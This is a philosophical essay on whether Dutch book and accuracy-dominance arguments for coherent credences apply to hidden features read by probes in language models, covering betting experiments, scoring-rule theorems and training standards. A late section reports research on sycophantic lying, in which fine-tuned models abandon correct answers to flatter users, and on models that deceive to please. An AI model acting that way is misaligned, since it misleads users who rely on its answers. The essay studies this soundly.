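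If the researcher doubles the original weights instead, the readings are 0.500, 0.155 and 0.059. They sum to 0.714, so now the bookmaker profits by buying the tickets. The hidden states are the same in all three versions, the horses keep their order, and no reading crosses 0.5. Only the probe has changed, so whether the readings are coherent can't depend on the feature alone.

If the premises of the betting argument hold, a person's bets determine the numerical scale of their credences. Someone who will pay at most 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a claim is true has a credence of 0.3 in that claim. For a feature on which nobody bets, something else has to determine the scale.

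The probability scale can come from labelled examples. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) computes two scores from the probabilities that a model gives to a pair of option letters. One score comes from asking the model whether its own answer is correct, and the other from asking, before it answers, whether it knows the answer. The researchers treat each score as a probability of being correct only after recalibrating it on labelled items. This is a reasonable way to get a useful confidence score, but the resulting scale reflects how often the labelled answers were right, and the network itself may not use that scale.

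A researcher could also pick whichever scale makes the readings coherent, but then their coherence would show very little. For example, readings of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 sum to 1.20, but multiplying their log-odds by 1.73 turns them into 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26, which sum to 1. Some multiplier will always work for three exclusive and exhaustive events with readings below a half, because the sum falls smoothly from 1.5 towards 0 as the multiplier grows from zero. It would mean more if a single multiplier worked for many sets of events at once, though even that would show only that a coherent scale exists.

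### What happens to the other premises?

The argument also assumes that the bettor will buy or sell at the stated price, but a feature doesn't trade. The model it belongs to can write that it accepts a bet, but Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this can reveal its credences. An experimenter can offer a person a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q. The experimenter can also pay for forecasts according to the Brier score, which gives someone who wants to maximise expected wealth a reason to report their real credence. A language model can't receive the payment, and it is unclear whether it would care about money even if it could.

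Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that researchers should instead look for beliefs inside the network, where they can inspect and edit everything. I think this is sensible, but it creates a problem for the betting argument. That argument uses bets to assign a number to a credence, and inspecting a hidden state does not replace them.

The premise about packages assumes a bettor who values several bets together. A network usually computes the hidden states for "Comet wins" and "Duke wins" in separate runs, and neither run contains a sum of the two tickets' values. Anyone who adds up the readings does so outside the network. The premise that money has linear value doesn't apply, because a feature doesn't value money at all.

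The last premise is that a sure loss is bad for the bettor. A feature has no interests that a loss could harm. Even when a model trades with real money, the money belongs to someone else, as it does when a stockbroker trades on a client's account. If the broker quotes foolish prices, the client, rather than the broker, has an excellent reason to want coherent ones.

The Dutch book argument therefore doesn't apply to a hidden feature by itself. The natural reply is that features belong to models that now act as agents and make choices, some of which are bets or close to it.

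### Do language models bet in line with their stated probabilities?

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) reports a pilot experiment that partly answers the worry about payment. Models staked a fictional currency on their answers and saw a running score. This incentive made them only slightly more accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. But answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99 per cent of the time, and answers backed by tiny stakes were much less reliable. So stakes can carry information even though nobody pays the model. A large stake suggests more confidence than a small one but, unlike a price, doesn't specify whether the credence is 0.8 or 0.95.

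Smolin and Wilder used bets with stated odds. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some of the questions posed the same decision in different words. One version told the model to act if the probability was above a third. Another said a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm. A third offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. An agent that maximises expected points should act in all three versions or in none.

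Smolin and Wilder tried to explain all of a model's answers about a case with a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its degree of belief. This worked well for the strongest models. A z inferred from some answers and used to predict others put between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs in the right order. For the best models, a single stated probability did over 90 per cent as well as z. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently, but this difference largely disappears in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder note that one could rationalise it as risk aversion. If that is right, the weaker models violate the premise that value is linear, and the bets they accept don't reveal their credences directly.

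The scale problem turns up here as well. In their main analysis, the probability that a model acts on question j follows

logit Pr(act) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z),

where logit is the log-odds. If we halve logit(z) for every case and double every βⱼ, the predicted choices stay exactly the same. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the model's stated probability equals z on average. One could instead fix it with the bets, by assuming that a model takes the two-to-one bet when z is above a third. For the weaker models the two methods would give different scales. Smolin and Wilder themselves say that such models can have degrees of belief without holding them directly as probabilities.

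Small models do worse. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six of them on 200 cases from 20 datasets. They first asked for a probability on the evidence alone. Then, in a fresh session, they gave the same evidence together with the costs of each kind of mistake and asked for both a probability and a decision. The model should act if its probability is at least

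cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act).

In one case, unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 100 / 1,100 = 0.091. Each decision was described in eight ways, including as a bet and as a trade. The models often chose an action that didn't follow from the probability they gave in the same answer. Their probabilities also changed when they saw the payoffs, although the evidence was the same.

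That second failure is a problem for measuring credences with bets, because a price measures a credence only if offering the ticket doesn't change it. The researchers then trained the models to keep their original probabilities and take the action that follows from them. The models became much more coherent, even in areas the training didn't cover. Before training, the models evidently stated probabilities but didn't bet in line with them, which Christensen thought could also be true of people.

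Results for the strongest models are more encouraging. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's choices in stylised medical diagnosis tasks could have been made by a nearly rational agent who really held the model's stated probabilities. The test makes no assumption about what the agent values. The stated probabilities were imperfect summaries of the information behind the decisions, but for the strongest models the discrepancies were small.

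Andrews describes a test that doesn't require the model to state probabilities or to value payoffs linearly. The model receives a budget and divides it between tickets that pay in different states of the world, at prices that vary from round to round. A theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito shows exactly when a single set of credences and a single utility function that isn't risk-seeking can explain all the choices. For example, suppose a buyer takes more rain tickets than dry tickets when both cost the same, but more dry tickets when the dry ones cost more. No single credence in rain fits both choices. In August 2026 Andrews wrote that nobody appeared to have run this test on a language model.

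### What if a feature sets the bets?

Suppose researchers find a feature that controls the price a model offers for a ticket on a sentence. Pushing the hidden state towards "true" raises the price, and pushing it the other way lowers it. This would be strong evidence of what Herrmann and Levinstein call use. It would also solve the scale problem, because the number for each hidden state would be the price it produces.

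It would also mean that those prices, rather than the probe's readings, have to be coherent, and the two need not match. A probe could read 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three horses while the rest of the network turned the same hidden states into prices of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.33. The readings would pass a coherence test, but the bookmaker would still make 23 cents. To apply the Dutch book argument to this feature, researchers would have to measure the prices.

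There is some evidence that features can influence a model's bets, as the reply requires, but such a feature need not be a credence in the proposition being bet on. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, report their confidence, and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Giving an answer is a kind of bet on its being right. In Google's Gemma 4, pushing the hidden states along a direction tied to reported confidence changed how the model decided. After a statistical adjustment, what remained of reported confidence still tracked the decision to commit, but its relation to correctness fell to near chance. Kumaran interprets the internal state as readiness to commit.

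*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) looks for signs of irrational betting in a model's hidden states at the moment of decision and tests whether changing those states changes the bet. A feature that raises a model's bets may be making the model more confident of winning or more willing to gamble, and we can't tell which from the size of the bet alone.

More than one feature may also affect the same choice. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compares a model's reported confidence with a calibrated confidence based on the probabilities of its answers. Each helped predict whether the model would abstain, even when the analysis controlled for the other. Suppose one feature puts rain at 0.7 and dry weather at 0.3, while another puts both at 0.5. If the model's price follows the first feature for the rain ticket and the second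 for the dry-weather ticket, the prices are 0.7 and 0.5, and a bookmaker can make 20 cents by selling it both tickets. The model is then open to a Dutch book even though both features are coherent on these scales.

Okcu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a model's choices and its beliefs as read by probes. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a maze described in text and recorded 3,194 decisions over 200 runs. They used probes to read the model's beliefs about its situation, and estimated how much it valued each situation from the moves it made. They then measured how much expected value each move gave up compared with the best move according to those beliefs. The average loss, which they call the belief–action gap, was 0.467 when they forced the model to move before any reasoning and 0.268 when it moved after reasoning.

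I would be cautious about concluding that the model ignores what it believes, because the estimated values were not very good. On decisions not used to fit them, they correctly predicted only 29.2 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it. Random guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent. If the estimated values are wrong, sensible moves will look like failures to act on the model's beliefs. Any method that infers credences from choices faces this difficulty, since a choice depends on both credences and values.

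The interventions are more informative. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning text from a different decision, the forced move usually followed the new text. Editing hidden states during the reasoning gave them only limited control over the move, even where the probes could read those states well. Their edits may have missed the right place, and the experiment covered only one model in one maze. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a feature that is easy to read must also determine the choice.

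### Does the argument do better without the loss?

Ramsey suggested, and Skyrms and Armendt developed, the view that incoherent credences are faulty because they assign the same thing two different values. Farquhar, citing Skyrms, also sees a problem with Dutch books beyond the danger of betting with predatory strangers. This version of the argument doesn't require money or a bookmaker, so it no longer matters that a model can't receive payment.

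The Dutch book argument works fairly well for stated probabilities. A ticket on the two bins together is worth exactly as much as a pair of tickets on the separate bins, yet the model's answers imply values of 0.8167 for the single ticket and 0.7833 for the pair. If the answers are the model's evaluations, they are inconsistent even if nobody trades on them.

With a feature, the scale problem returns. Whether the three horses' tickets are together worth $1.00 or $1.23 depends on the weights in the probe, so a failure to add up isn't yet an inconsistency in the network. Some faults don't depend on the scale, though:

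- If "Lisbon is south of Madrid" and "Madrid is north of Lisbon" lie at different points along the feature, no stretching of the scale will bring them together.
- If "Comet wins and it rains" lies closer to "true" than "Comet wins", every scale that preserves the order will give the conjunction the higher number.
- If "Comet wins" lies above "Duke wins", then "Comet or Echo wins" should lie above "Duke or Echo wins", given that only one horse can win.

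These tests use only the order of the sentences along the feature. They require less than the full probability axioms, but researchers can run them without setting any prices. The reading of the Dutch book argument that doesn't involve a loss therefore applies to more of a network's internals than the original argument does.

Whether breaking one of these rules is a fault depends on what the feature is. A feature that tracks how familiar a sentence sounds may correctly rank a well-known conjunction above one of its parts. The rules apply to states that evaluate how likely propositions are to be true, and the argument assumes that the feature is one of them. A researcher who has other reasons to think a feature is a credence, such as its effect on the model's choices, can use the argument to conclude that the network has gone wrong when the feature's ordering breaks a rule. But if the researcher's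 only evidence is a set of coherent readings, the argument can't show that the feature is a credence.

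## How does the accuracy-dominance argument work, and what does it assume?

A person with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has a problem even if nobody offers them a bet. Their Brier score, where lower is better, is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 in either case, so the person could have known they would be more accurate without knowing whether it would rain.

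One set of credences accuracy-dominates another if it is more accurate in every possible world, where a "world" only has to settle which of the propositions under discussion are true. The argument claims that every incoherent set is dominated by some coherent set, and that no coherent set is dominated. Being less accurate than an alternative in every world plays the same role here as the sure loss in the Dutch book argument.

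### Moving to the nearest coherent credences

We can see why this always works for the Brier score by treating each set of credences as a point. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain are the point (0.6, 0.6). The rainy world is (1, 0) and the dry world is (0, 1). The Brier score is the squared distance from the credences to the actual world. Coherent pairs of credences sum to 1, so they form the line segment between the two worlds.

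The same picture holds for any finite list of propositions. Credences are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of the truth values in the possible worlds, with the same weights on atoms as before. This fact, which Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) credit to de Finetti in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, implies that any mixture of coherent credences is also coherent.

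Let c be some incoherent credences, g the coherent credences nearest to c, and v the truth values in any world. Starting from g, move a small fraction ε of the way towards v. The new point is a mixture of coherent points, so it is coherent, and it can't be nearer to c than g is:

|g − c|² ≤ |g + ε(v − g) − c|² = |g − c|² + 2ε(g − c)·(v − g) + ε²|v − g|².

(The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up.) Subtracting |g − c|² from both sides and dividing by ε leaves

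0 ≤ 2(g − c)·(v − g) + ε|v − g|².

This holds however small ε is, so (g − c)·(v − g) can't be negative. Now expand the Brier score of c:

|v − c|² = |v − g|² + |g − c|² + 2(g − c)·(v − g) ≥ |v − g|² + |g − c|².

The left-hand side is the score of c in this world, and |v − g|² is the score of g. In every world, therefore, moving from c to g improves the score by at least |g − c|², the squared distance moved.

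In the rain example, g is (0.5, 0.5). Each credence moves by 0.1, so the squared distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, which equals the improvement from 0.52 to 0.50. In other cases, the improvement is larger in some worlds than in others. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in B and 0.8 in "A and B" should move to 0.75 in both, a squared distance of 0.005. Their score improves by exactly that amount if B and the conjunction are both true or both false. If only B is true, it falls by 0.105, from 0.73 to 0.625.

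This proof depends on logic only for its list of worlds. Suppose "it will rain" could also be neither true nor false, as Dies and colleagues allow in their probes. The philosopher Robert Williams argues that the ideal credence in such a proposition is 0, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011). If "it will not rain" is then also neither true nor false, the list gains the world (0, 0). Credences of 0.3 and 0.3 are now a weighted average of worlds, so no other credences dominate them, although they sum to only 0.6.

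### Why coherent credences are safe

Like the Dutch book argument, the accuracy-dominance argument needs its converse, that coherent credences are not dominated. If they were, the fact that incoherent credences are dominated would be no reason to prefer coherent ones.

Someone with a credence of p in a proposition can calculate how well a credence of x should be expected to score:

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

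The expected score is smallest when x = p. Predd and colleagues give the example of a credence of 0.6, under which the expected score is 0.24 for 0.6 itself and 0.2425 for 0.65. For a whole set of coherent credences, the weights on the worlds determine the expected score of any rival set, which is always worse than the original's by the squared distance between the two. A rival that did at least as well in every world couldn't do worse on average, so no such rival exists.

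Some natural-looking measures fail this test. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones, and exactly one of three horses will win. Credences of 1/3 in each horse winning then score 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever horse wins. Credences of 0 in each are incoherent, because one horse must win, but they always score 1 and so dominate the credences of 1/3.

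A strictly proper scoring rule prevents this because each coherent credence function has a better expected score, by its own probabilities, than any other credence function. Plain differences, where lower scores are better, aren't strictly proper. If the probability is 0.6, a credence of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.48, but a credence of 0.65 has an expected score of 0.47.

### The theorem for other scores

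Predd and colleagues proved both halves of the result for a large class of scores. The total must be additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate scores for the separate propositions. Each of these must be strictly proper and continuous, so that it doesn't jump as the credence changes. Under these conditions:

- For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores strictly better in every world.
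- For a coherent set, no other set scores at least as well in every world.

The logarithmic score belongs to this class. It penalises a credence of x by −log x if the proposition is true and by −log(1 − x) if it is false. With natural logarithms, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 receive a total penalty of about 1.43 whichever weather occurs, compared with 1.39 for 0.5 and 0.5. The theorem also allows a different score for each proposition.

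The proof follows the same route as before, with the squared distance replaced by a quantity called a Bregman divergence:

d(y, x) = Φ(y) − Φ(x) − ∇Φ(x)·(y − x).

Here Φ(x) is minus the total score that the credences x expect for themselves, and ∇Φ is its gradient. For the Brier score, d(y, x) is just |y − x|². In general, the score of c in world v is d(v, c) plus a constant that depends only on the world. When the score is bounded, moving to the coherent g with the smallest d(g, c) improves the score by at least d(g, c). (Unbounded scores such as the logarithmic one need some extra steps when a credence is exactly 0 or 1.)

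Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for discontinuous scores. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, reports that later proofs removed the need for additivity, and shows exactly how far one can relax continuity. Continuity can't simply be dropped, because Pruss constructs a strictly proper score for two outcomes that jumps when they become equally likely. The jump leaves a gap in the scores that coherent credences can get, and an incoherent set of credences whose score falls in that gap can be undominated.

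### Joyce's argument

The accuracy-dominance argument uses older mathematics from de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who imagined a miser who receives a dollar for naming a number for each proposition and later repays part of the dollar according to a quadratic score. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, works through an example in which the miser names 0.6 for X and 0.2 for not-X. The repayment in dollars is half the Brier score, which comes to 10 cents if X is true and 50 cents if it is false. Naming 0.7 and 0.3 would have saved the miser a cent in either case.

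Joyce thought the Dutch book argument showed only what is prudent for people who want money. He wanted to show that incoherent credences are bad as representations of the world. Roger Rosenkrantz had already argued in 1981 that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate by the Brier score, but Joyce thought Rosenkrantz had begged the question. Joyce laid down conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet, and proved that, by any such measure, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that dominates it.

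The conditions proved hard to defend. One says that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate in some world, the set halfway between them must be strictly less inaccurate there. Joyce's reason was that if a change doesn't improve accuracy, going equally far again in the same direction shouldn't either. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, objects that two of the conditions, including this one, are implausible and that the argument fails without them. Maher points out that Joyce's reason shows only that the halfway set must be no more inaccurate than the other two, which isn't enough for the proof.

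In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), Joyce agreed that some of the conditions were poorly justified and stronger than necessary, and that the earlier paper hadn't adequately defended the converse, that coherent credences are never dominated. The later argument directly requires any legitimate measure to satisfy this converse. To justify the requirement, Joyce says that any coherent credences could match the objective chances. Someone who learned only the chances would have to adopt those credences, so a measure that ranked another set at least as high in every world would be getting something wrong.

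Alan Hájek replies that some credences couldn't be chances, such as credences about the chances themselves. The encyclopedia adds a more awkward objection, in which a mischievous god tells you that some incoherent credences are the only rational response to your evidence. Parallel reasoning would protect those credences from domination too, unless we already assume that rational credences are coherent.

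### Four premises

The theorem is about numbers and truth values. To get from there to a criticism of someone's credences, the argument needs four premises:

- The state represents propositions as more or less likely to be true.
- Accuracy is the standard by which the state succeeds or fails.
- The scoring rule is a legitimate measure of inaccuracy.
- Being dominated is a defect.

Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, not a guess at it. A credence of 1/4 that the top card of a shuffled deck is a spade is a good estimate, even though the truth value can only be 0 or 1. A hygrometer's reading of 0.6 measures humidity and isn't an estimate of whether it will rain, so the reading isn't wrong if the day stays dry.

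The premise about accuracy is usually stated more strongly. *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection* starts from the claim that accuracy is the only fundamental source of epistemic value. The word "only" matters because if credences could also be good in some independent way, such as by fitting the evidence, a more accurate set might still be worse overall. In his later paper, Joyce leaves room for other virtues but regards accuracy as an overriding one.

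One good argument for strictly proper scores doesn't start from coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes a test developed by Williams and Richard Pettigrew. If two of three propositions are true and you must give all three the same credence, the most accurate choice should be 2/3. Among continuous and additive measures, exactly the strictly proper ones always pass this kind of test. Adding up the absolute differences between credences and truth values fails, because credences of 2/3 get a total of 4/3, while credences of 1 get a total of 1, and a lower total counts as more accurate.

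Even so, the legitimate measures might include some that the theorem doesn't cover. Accuracy about some propositions matters more than accuracy about others, and fixed weights can reflect this without affecting the theorem. But the weights might vary between worlds. For example, accuracy about your brother's welfare matters a lot if you have a brother and hardly at all if you don't. Levinstein has shown that the dominance argument fails if the weights can vary like this.

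The sets of credences being compared must also cover the same propositions. Credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in "no rain" score 0.50, but a person could score 0.25 by having a credence of 0.5 in rain and no opinion about "no rain". Averaging the scores instead of adding them doesn't help, because someone whose only opinion is certainty in a tautology would then get the best average.

Being dominated doesn't make an option irrational in every decision. If someone offers you as many dollars as the whole number you name, every answer is dominated by a larger one, but you still have to name a number. Pettigrew therefore counts an option as irrational only if it is dominated by one that is not itself dominated. Incoherent credences meet this condition because the credences that dominate them are coherent and, by the converse half of the theorem, nothing dominates coherent credences.

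### Which credences should replace the incoherent ones?

Which replacements dominate a pair of incoherent credences can depend on which legitimate accuracy measure is used. Consider credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. By the Brier score, the coherent pairs that dominate them have a credence in heads between about 0.526 and 0.570. If accuracy about heads counts nine times as much as accuracy about tails, the range is about 0.658 to 0.676. No pair, coherent or not, dominates the original credences by both measures. Aaron Bronfman objected that if every replacement is bad by some legitimate measure, perhaps a person may reasonably keep the original credences.

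One reply is that each person has a particular accuracy measure that gives them definite advice. That is hard to believe, because the arguments for these measures are compatible with so many of them. A better reply is that a rule can be correct without telling people who break it how to fix their beliefs. *Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran 2015) defends a similar rule for beliefs that don't come in degrees. If another set of beliefs dominates yours, you are doing something wrong, but the set you ought to have may be neither yours nor one that dominates it.

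The same example raises a problem about evidence. Suppose you know that the coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson note that every set of credences that dominates yours has a credence in heads other than 0.7. If your credence in heads stays at 0.7, only your credence in tails can change, and any change that makes you more accurate if the coin lands one way makes you less accurate if it lands the other. So to adopt any of those sets, you would have to give up the one credence that certainly matches your evidence.

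The obvious repair is to keep 0.7 for heads and lower tails to 0.3. This pair is coherent and fits the evidence, but it doesn't dominate the original because it is less accurate if the coin lands tails, scoring 0.98 against the original's 0.65. Easwaran's point about his own rule helps here, because we can use the rule to reject the original credences without having to adopt one of their dominators. But Easwaran and Fitelson can answer that being dominated is a defect only if some dominator fits the evidence as well as the original credences do.

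Pettigrew's *Accuracy and Evidence* (2013) considers four ways to make the goal of matching the evidence precise, including one on which it limits which credences a person may choose. Those who hold that accuracy is the only value also try to derive the rules of evidence from accuracy, with separate arguments for following known chances and for updating on new information. Christopher Meacham replies that these arguments rely on different decision rules, which may not be compatible. The evidential objection is weaker than it looks in the coin case, because a 0.7 chance of heads leaves only 0.3 for tails, so a credence of 0.6 in tails hardly matches the evidence. But this reply assumes that credences should inherit the coherence of chances, so the case for coherence no longer rests on the dominance theorem alone.

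### Is accuracy an aim or a standard?

The argument borrows its rule about domination from decision theory, where people choose between actions. Joyce (1998) encourages the comparison by saying that a rational agent must "strive" for accurate credences. Similarly, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009) say in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* that an agent ought to minimise the inaccuracy of their partial beliefs. On this reading, an agent chooses between credences as they would between actions, and aims to keep inaccuracy low.

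Taking this literally causes problems when credences affect the facts. Hilary Greaves and Michael Caie raised cases of this kind, and the encyclopedia gives a version with a mind reader who controls whether A is true. If your credences are exactly 0.99 in A and 0.005 in not-A, the mind reader makes A true. Otherwise, the mind reader makes A false if your credence in A is above 0.5 and true if it isn't.

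The credences 0.99 and 0.005 are incoherent, and 0.9925 and 0.0075 dominate them. But if you switched, A would become false and your Brier score would rise from about 0.0001 to about 1.97. No coherent credences would score better than 0.50. Someone choosing credences for accuracy should therefore choose the incoherent ones.

Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from cases where holding certain credences would change the facts. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the rule against dominated options, and therefore the requirement of coherence, doesn't apply in these cases. Caie and Selim Berker take them as a reason to give up the argument. Jason Konek and Levinstein keep the rule for credences but not for actions. They argue that credences, unlike actions, are meant to fit the world rather than change it, so we should compare two sets of credences against the same facts, even if holding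 one of them would have changed those facts.

Joyce's later paper also moves away from treating credences as choices. It describes a score as a tool that other people can use to assess someone's credences, whatever that person wants. Joyce doubts that people choose their credences: "Believing is not an action." A poor score is a criticism of the belief and doesn't imply that the believer should have done anything differently. Even the 1998 paper says that we should judge involuntary beliefs by whether they are true.

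Only the decision-theoretic version assumes an agent who could adopt other credences and has accuracy as a goal. The evaluative version doesn't need such an agent, so it avoids some of the objections. It needs no rule for which replacement to adopt, and it can compare credences world by world, regardless of what would happen if someone switched.

The evaluative version still needs a reason why accuracy is the right standard for the state in question. Joyce mentions three explanations of why truth is the right standard for full beliefs, and says that much the same explanations are available for credences. Believers may have an intellectual duty to seek the truth, being committed to the truth may be part of what it is to believe something, or the standard may come from our practice of calling people justified or rational. All three start from people who have beliefs, so extending any of them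 to a state inside a language model would take a separate argument that accuracy is the standard for that state too.

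## Do a network's hidden features aim at the truth, as the accuracy argument requires?

Each kind of state that represents the world has its own standard of correctness, and the standard for belief is truth. For example, an accountant who believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but one who only imagines it hasn't. Hofweber and colleagues use a similar contrast to explain how beliefs differ from other representational states. The accuracy argument is a criticism of incoherent credences by the standard of truth, so it applies to a hidden feature only if inaccuracy is a fault in that feature. Hofweber and colleagues make the fullest case that some language models contain states whose standard is truth.

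### Pre-trained and fine-tuned models

Hofweber and colleagues begin with models that have only been pre-trained. Pre-training adjusts a model to predict text, so its internal states function well when they help with that. The model may well represent the world, and a true representation will usually help. But if a simpler, false representation predicted the text better, it would not be defective by the standard of pre-training. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models generally have no beliefs, even if their internal states represent the world.

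Training text also contradicts itself. Some people write that a diet works and others write that it doesn't, so a model that has learned the text well may lean towards "yes" on both "Does it work?" and "Does it fail?". Hofweber and colleagues think people ought to be coherent because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Requiring a pre-trained model to be coherent would mean requiring it to learn its text less faithfully.

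Fine-tuning, which often relies on people's ratings of a model's answers, can change the standard. If raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states acquire the function of contributing to truthfulness, and so can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think giving the model a camera, or training it on text chosen for its truth, could have the same effect. Once truth is the standard, Joyce's argument applies to the model's credences as it does to a person's.

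The distinction between the two kinds of model is less sharp than this suggests. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss theories on which a state's history of selection determines what it represents. Toads have visual states that fire at small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured these states because they helped toads catch flies. On these theories, that history gives the states the function of representing such objects, even though selection depends only on survival and reproduction. Pre-training selects weights that lower the model's loss, its penalty for bad predictions. Some grasp of physics makes it easier to predict the next word of a physics textbook, so pre-training might give a feature the function of tracking the world.

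Pre-training would make truth the standard for a feature only where tracking the world improves prediction. Many people have written, falsely, that humans use only ten per cent of their brains, and a feature that tracks what people write predicts their sentences better than one that tracks what is true. Hofweber and colleagues are therefore right that pre-training doesn't make truth the standard everywhere, but it may do so for some features on subjects where writers are mostly reliable.

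They say that training on text that merely happens to be true isn't enough to make a network's states aim at the truth, because truth has to be part of the model's purpose. If two laboratories trained identical networks on the same true sentences in the same order, but one chose the sentences for their truth and the other for their short words, the finished networks would have identical weights. Yet only the first network would have states that aim at the truth. Oddly, on this view, examining the hidden states could not settle whether the accuracy argument applies to them.

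### A credence defined on answers

Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in p as the share of assent among its assenting and dissenting answers to "Is it the case that p?". They exclude answers such as "I am quite sure that p" because a model should say it is sure only if its credence is high, and counting such answers as assent would make them part of the credence they ought to match. In practice, a researcher can approximate the credence using only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

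Suppose a model's credence, on this definition, is 0.75 that a bridge will open by June and 0.5 that it will not. The nearest coherent pair is 0.625 and 0.375, which improves the Brier score by about 0.03 whether or not the bridge opens. If truth is the standard for these credences, their incoherence is a flaw that we can detect without knowing anything about the bridge.

But these credences, which Hofweber and colleagues call "revealed belief", are defined by the model's answers. A probe on the same model's hidden states might read 0.9 and 0.1 for the two sentences about the bridge, or 0.6 and 0.6, and the definition wouldn't apply to either pair. To argue that logical consistency is a norm for a model's internal states, Hofweber and colleagues further assume that the model has belief-like states and that these have the right causal connection to its text. The aim of producing truthful text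 then extends to those states.

Those assumptions are reasonable in an argument about whether beliefs inside a model ought to be coherent. They are less helpful to a researcher who has found a direction in the hidden states and wants to know whether it is a belief, because making them means assuming that it is.

One can also hold answers to a standard without attributing any belief to the model. *The Polite Liar* (2025) does this explicitly when it treats "Your package arrives Tuesday" as an unjustified assertion if the model has no access to tracking data, whatever its internal states are like. A truth standard for answers therefore doesn't imply a truth standard for anything inside the network.

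### Does fine-tuning reward truth or approval?

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may connect a model only to what the raters believe. This matters for the accuracy argument because it relies on the truth being consistent, and the raters' beliefs may not be.

Suppose three raters judge answers about A, B and "A and B", and developers reward whatever the majority approves. The first rater believes both A and B, the second believes only A, and the third believes only B. Each rater's beliefs are consistent, but the majority approves A and approves B while rejecting "A and B".

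| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | yes | yes | yes |
| Second rater | yes | no | no |
| Third rater | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If we score readings by their distance from the majority's verdicts, then readings of 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for their conjunction get a perfect score. But these readings are incoherent, because no possible world makes A and B true and their conjunction false. Every coherent set of readings scores worse. The theorem works for truth because the truth values in every possible world are coherent, but a majority's verdicts may not be.

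Approval and truth coincide on many questions, but they differ when a model flatters its user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked models exam questions in science and mathematics, then repeated each question with a short biography in which the user claimed expertise and proposed an answer. The models sometimes abandoned their original answer for the user's, which the researchers counted as sycophantic lying. They tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could distinguish these cases from those in which the model kept its answer.

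Ying and colleagues scored a probe by how often it ranked a random honest case above a random lie, where guessing would score 0.5. Before fine-tuning, the score was 0.74 for both of the Meta Llama models, which have 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, it was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. Fine-tuning moved the models' representation of sycophantic lies further from their representation of other falsehoods. They suggest this may help explain why fine-tuned models flatter users more than pre-trained ones.

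The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning simply makes truth the standard for everything inside a model, though it doesn't show what the raters rewarded. A probe trained on every kind of example, including the sycophantic ones, detected those lies well, so the result doesn't show that the models stopped representing the truth.

A reward for approval could even favour accurate features. Herrmann and Levinstein describe fine-tuning as making models better at telling users what they want to hear, but point out that a deceiver does better with true beliefs. A model that flatters a chemist, for example, is less likely to be caught if it represents some chemistry correctly. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model whose answers change between conversations might have a stable goal of pleasing its users, and say things it doesn't believe. So a model's answers could be judged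 by approval while some of its features have the function of tracking truth.

### Does a standard for answers reach every feature?

A language model needs to represent what its user believes in order to correct the user's mistakes. A feature that does this works well if it registers the user's beliefs, even when they are false or contradict each other. Similarly, a newspaper's file of rumours helps it print the truth even though some of the rumours are false, because the file is meant to record what people are saying, and reporters check the rumours before printing anything. Applying the accuracy argument to the feature would wrongly treat the user's false or contradictory beliefs as defects in the feature.

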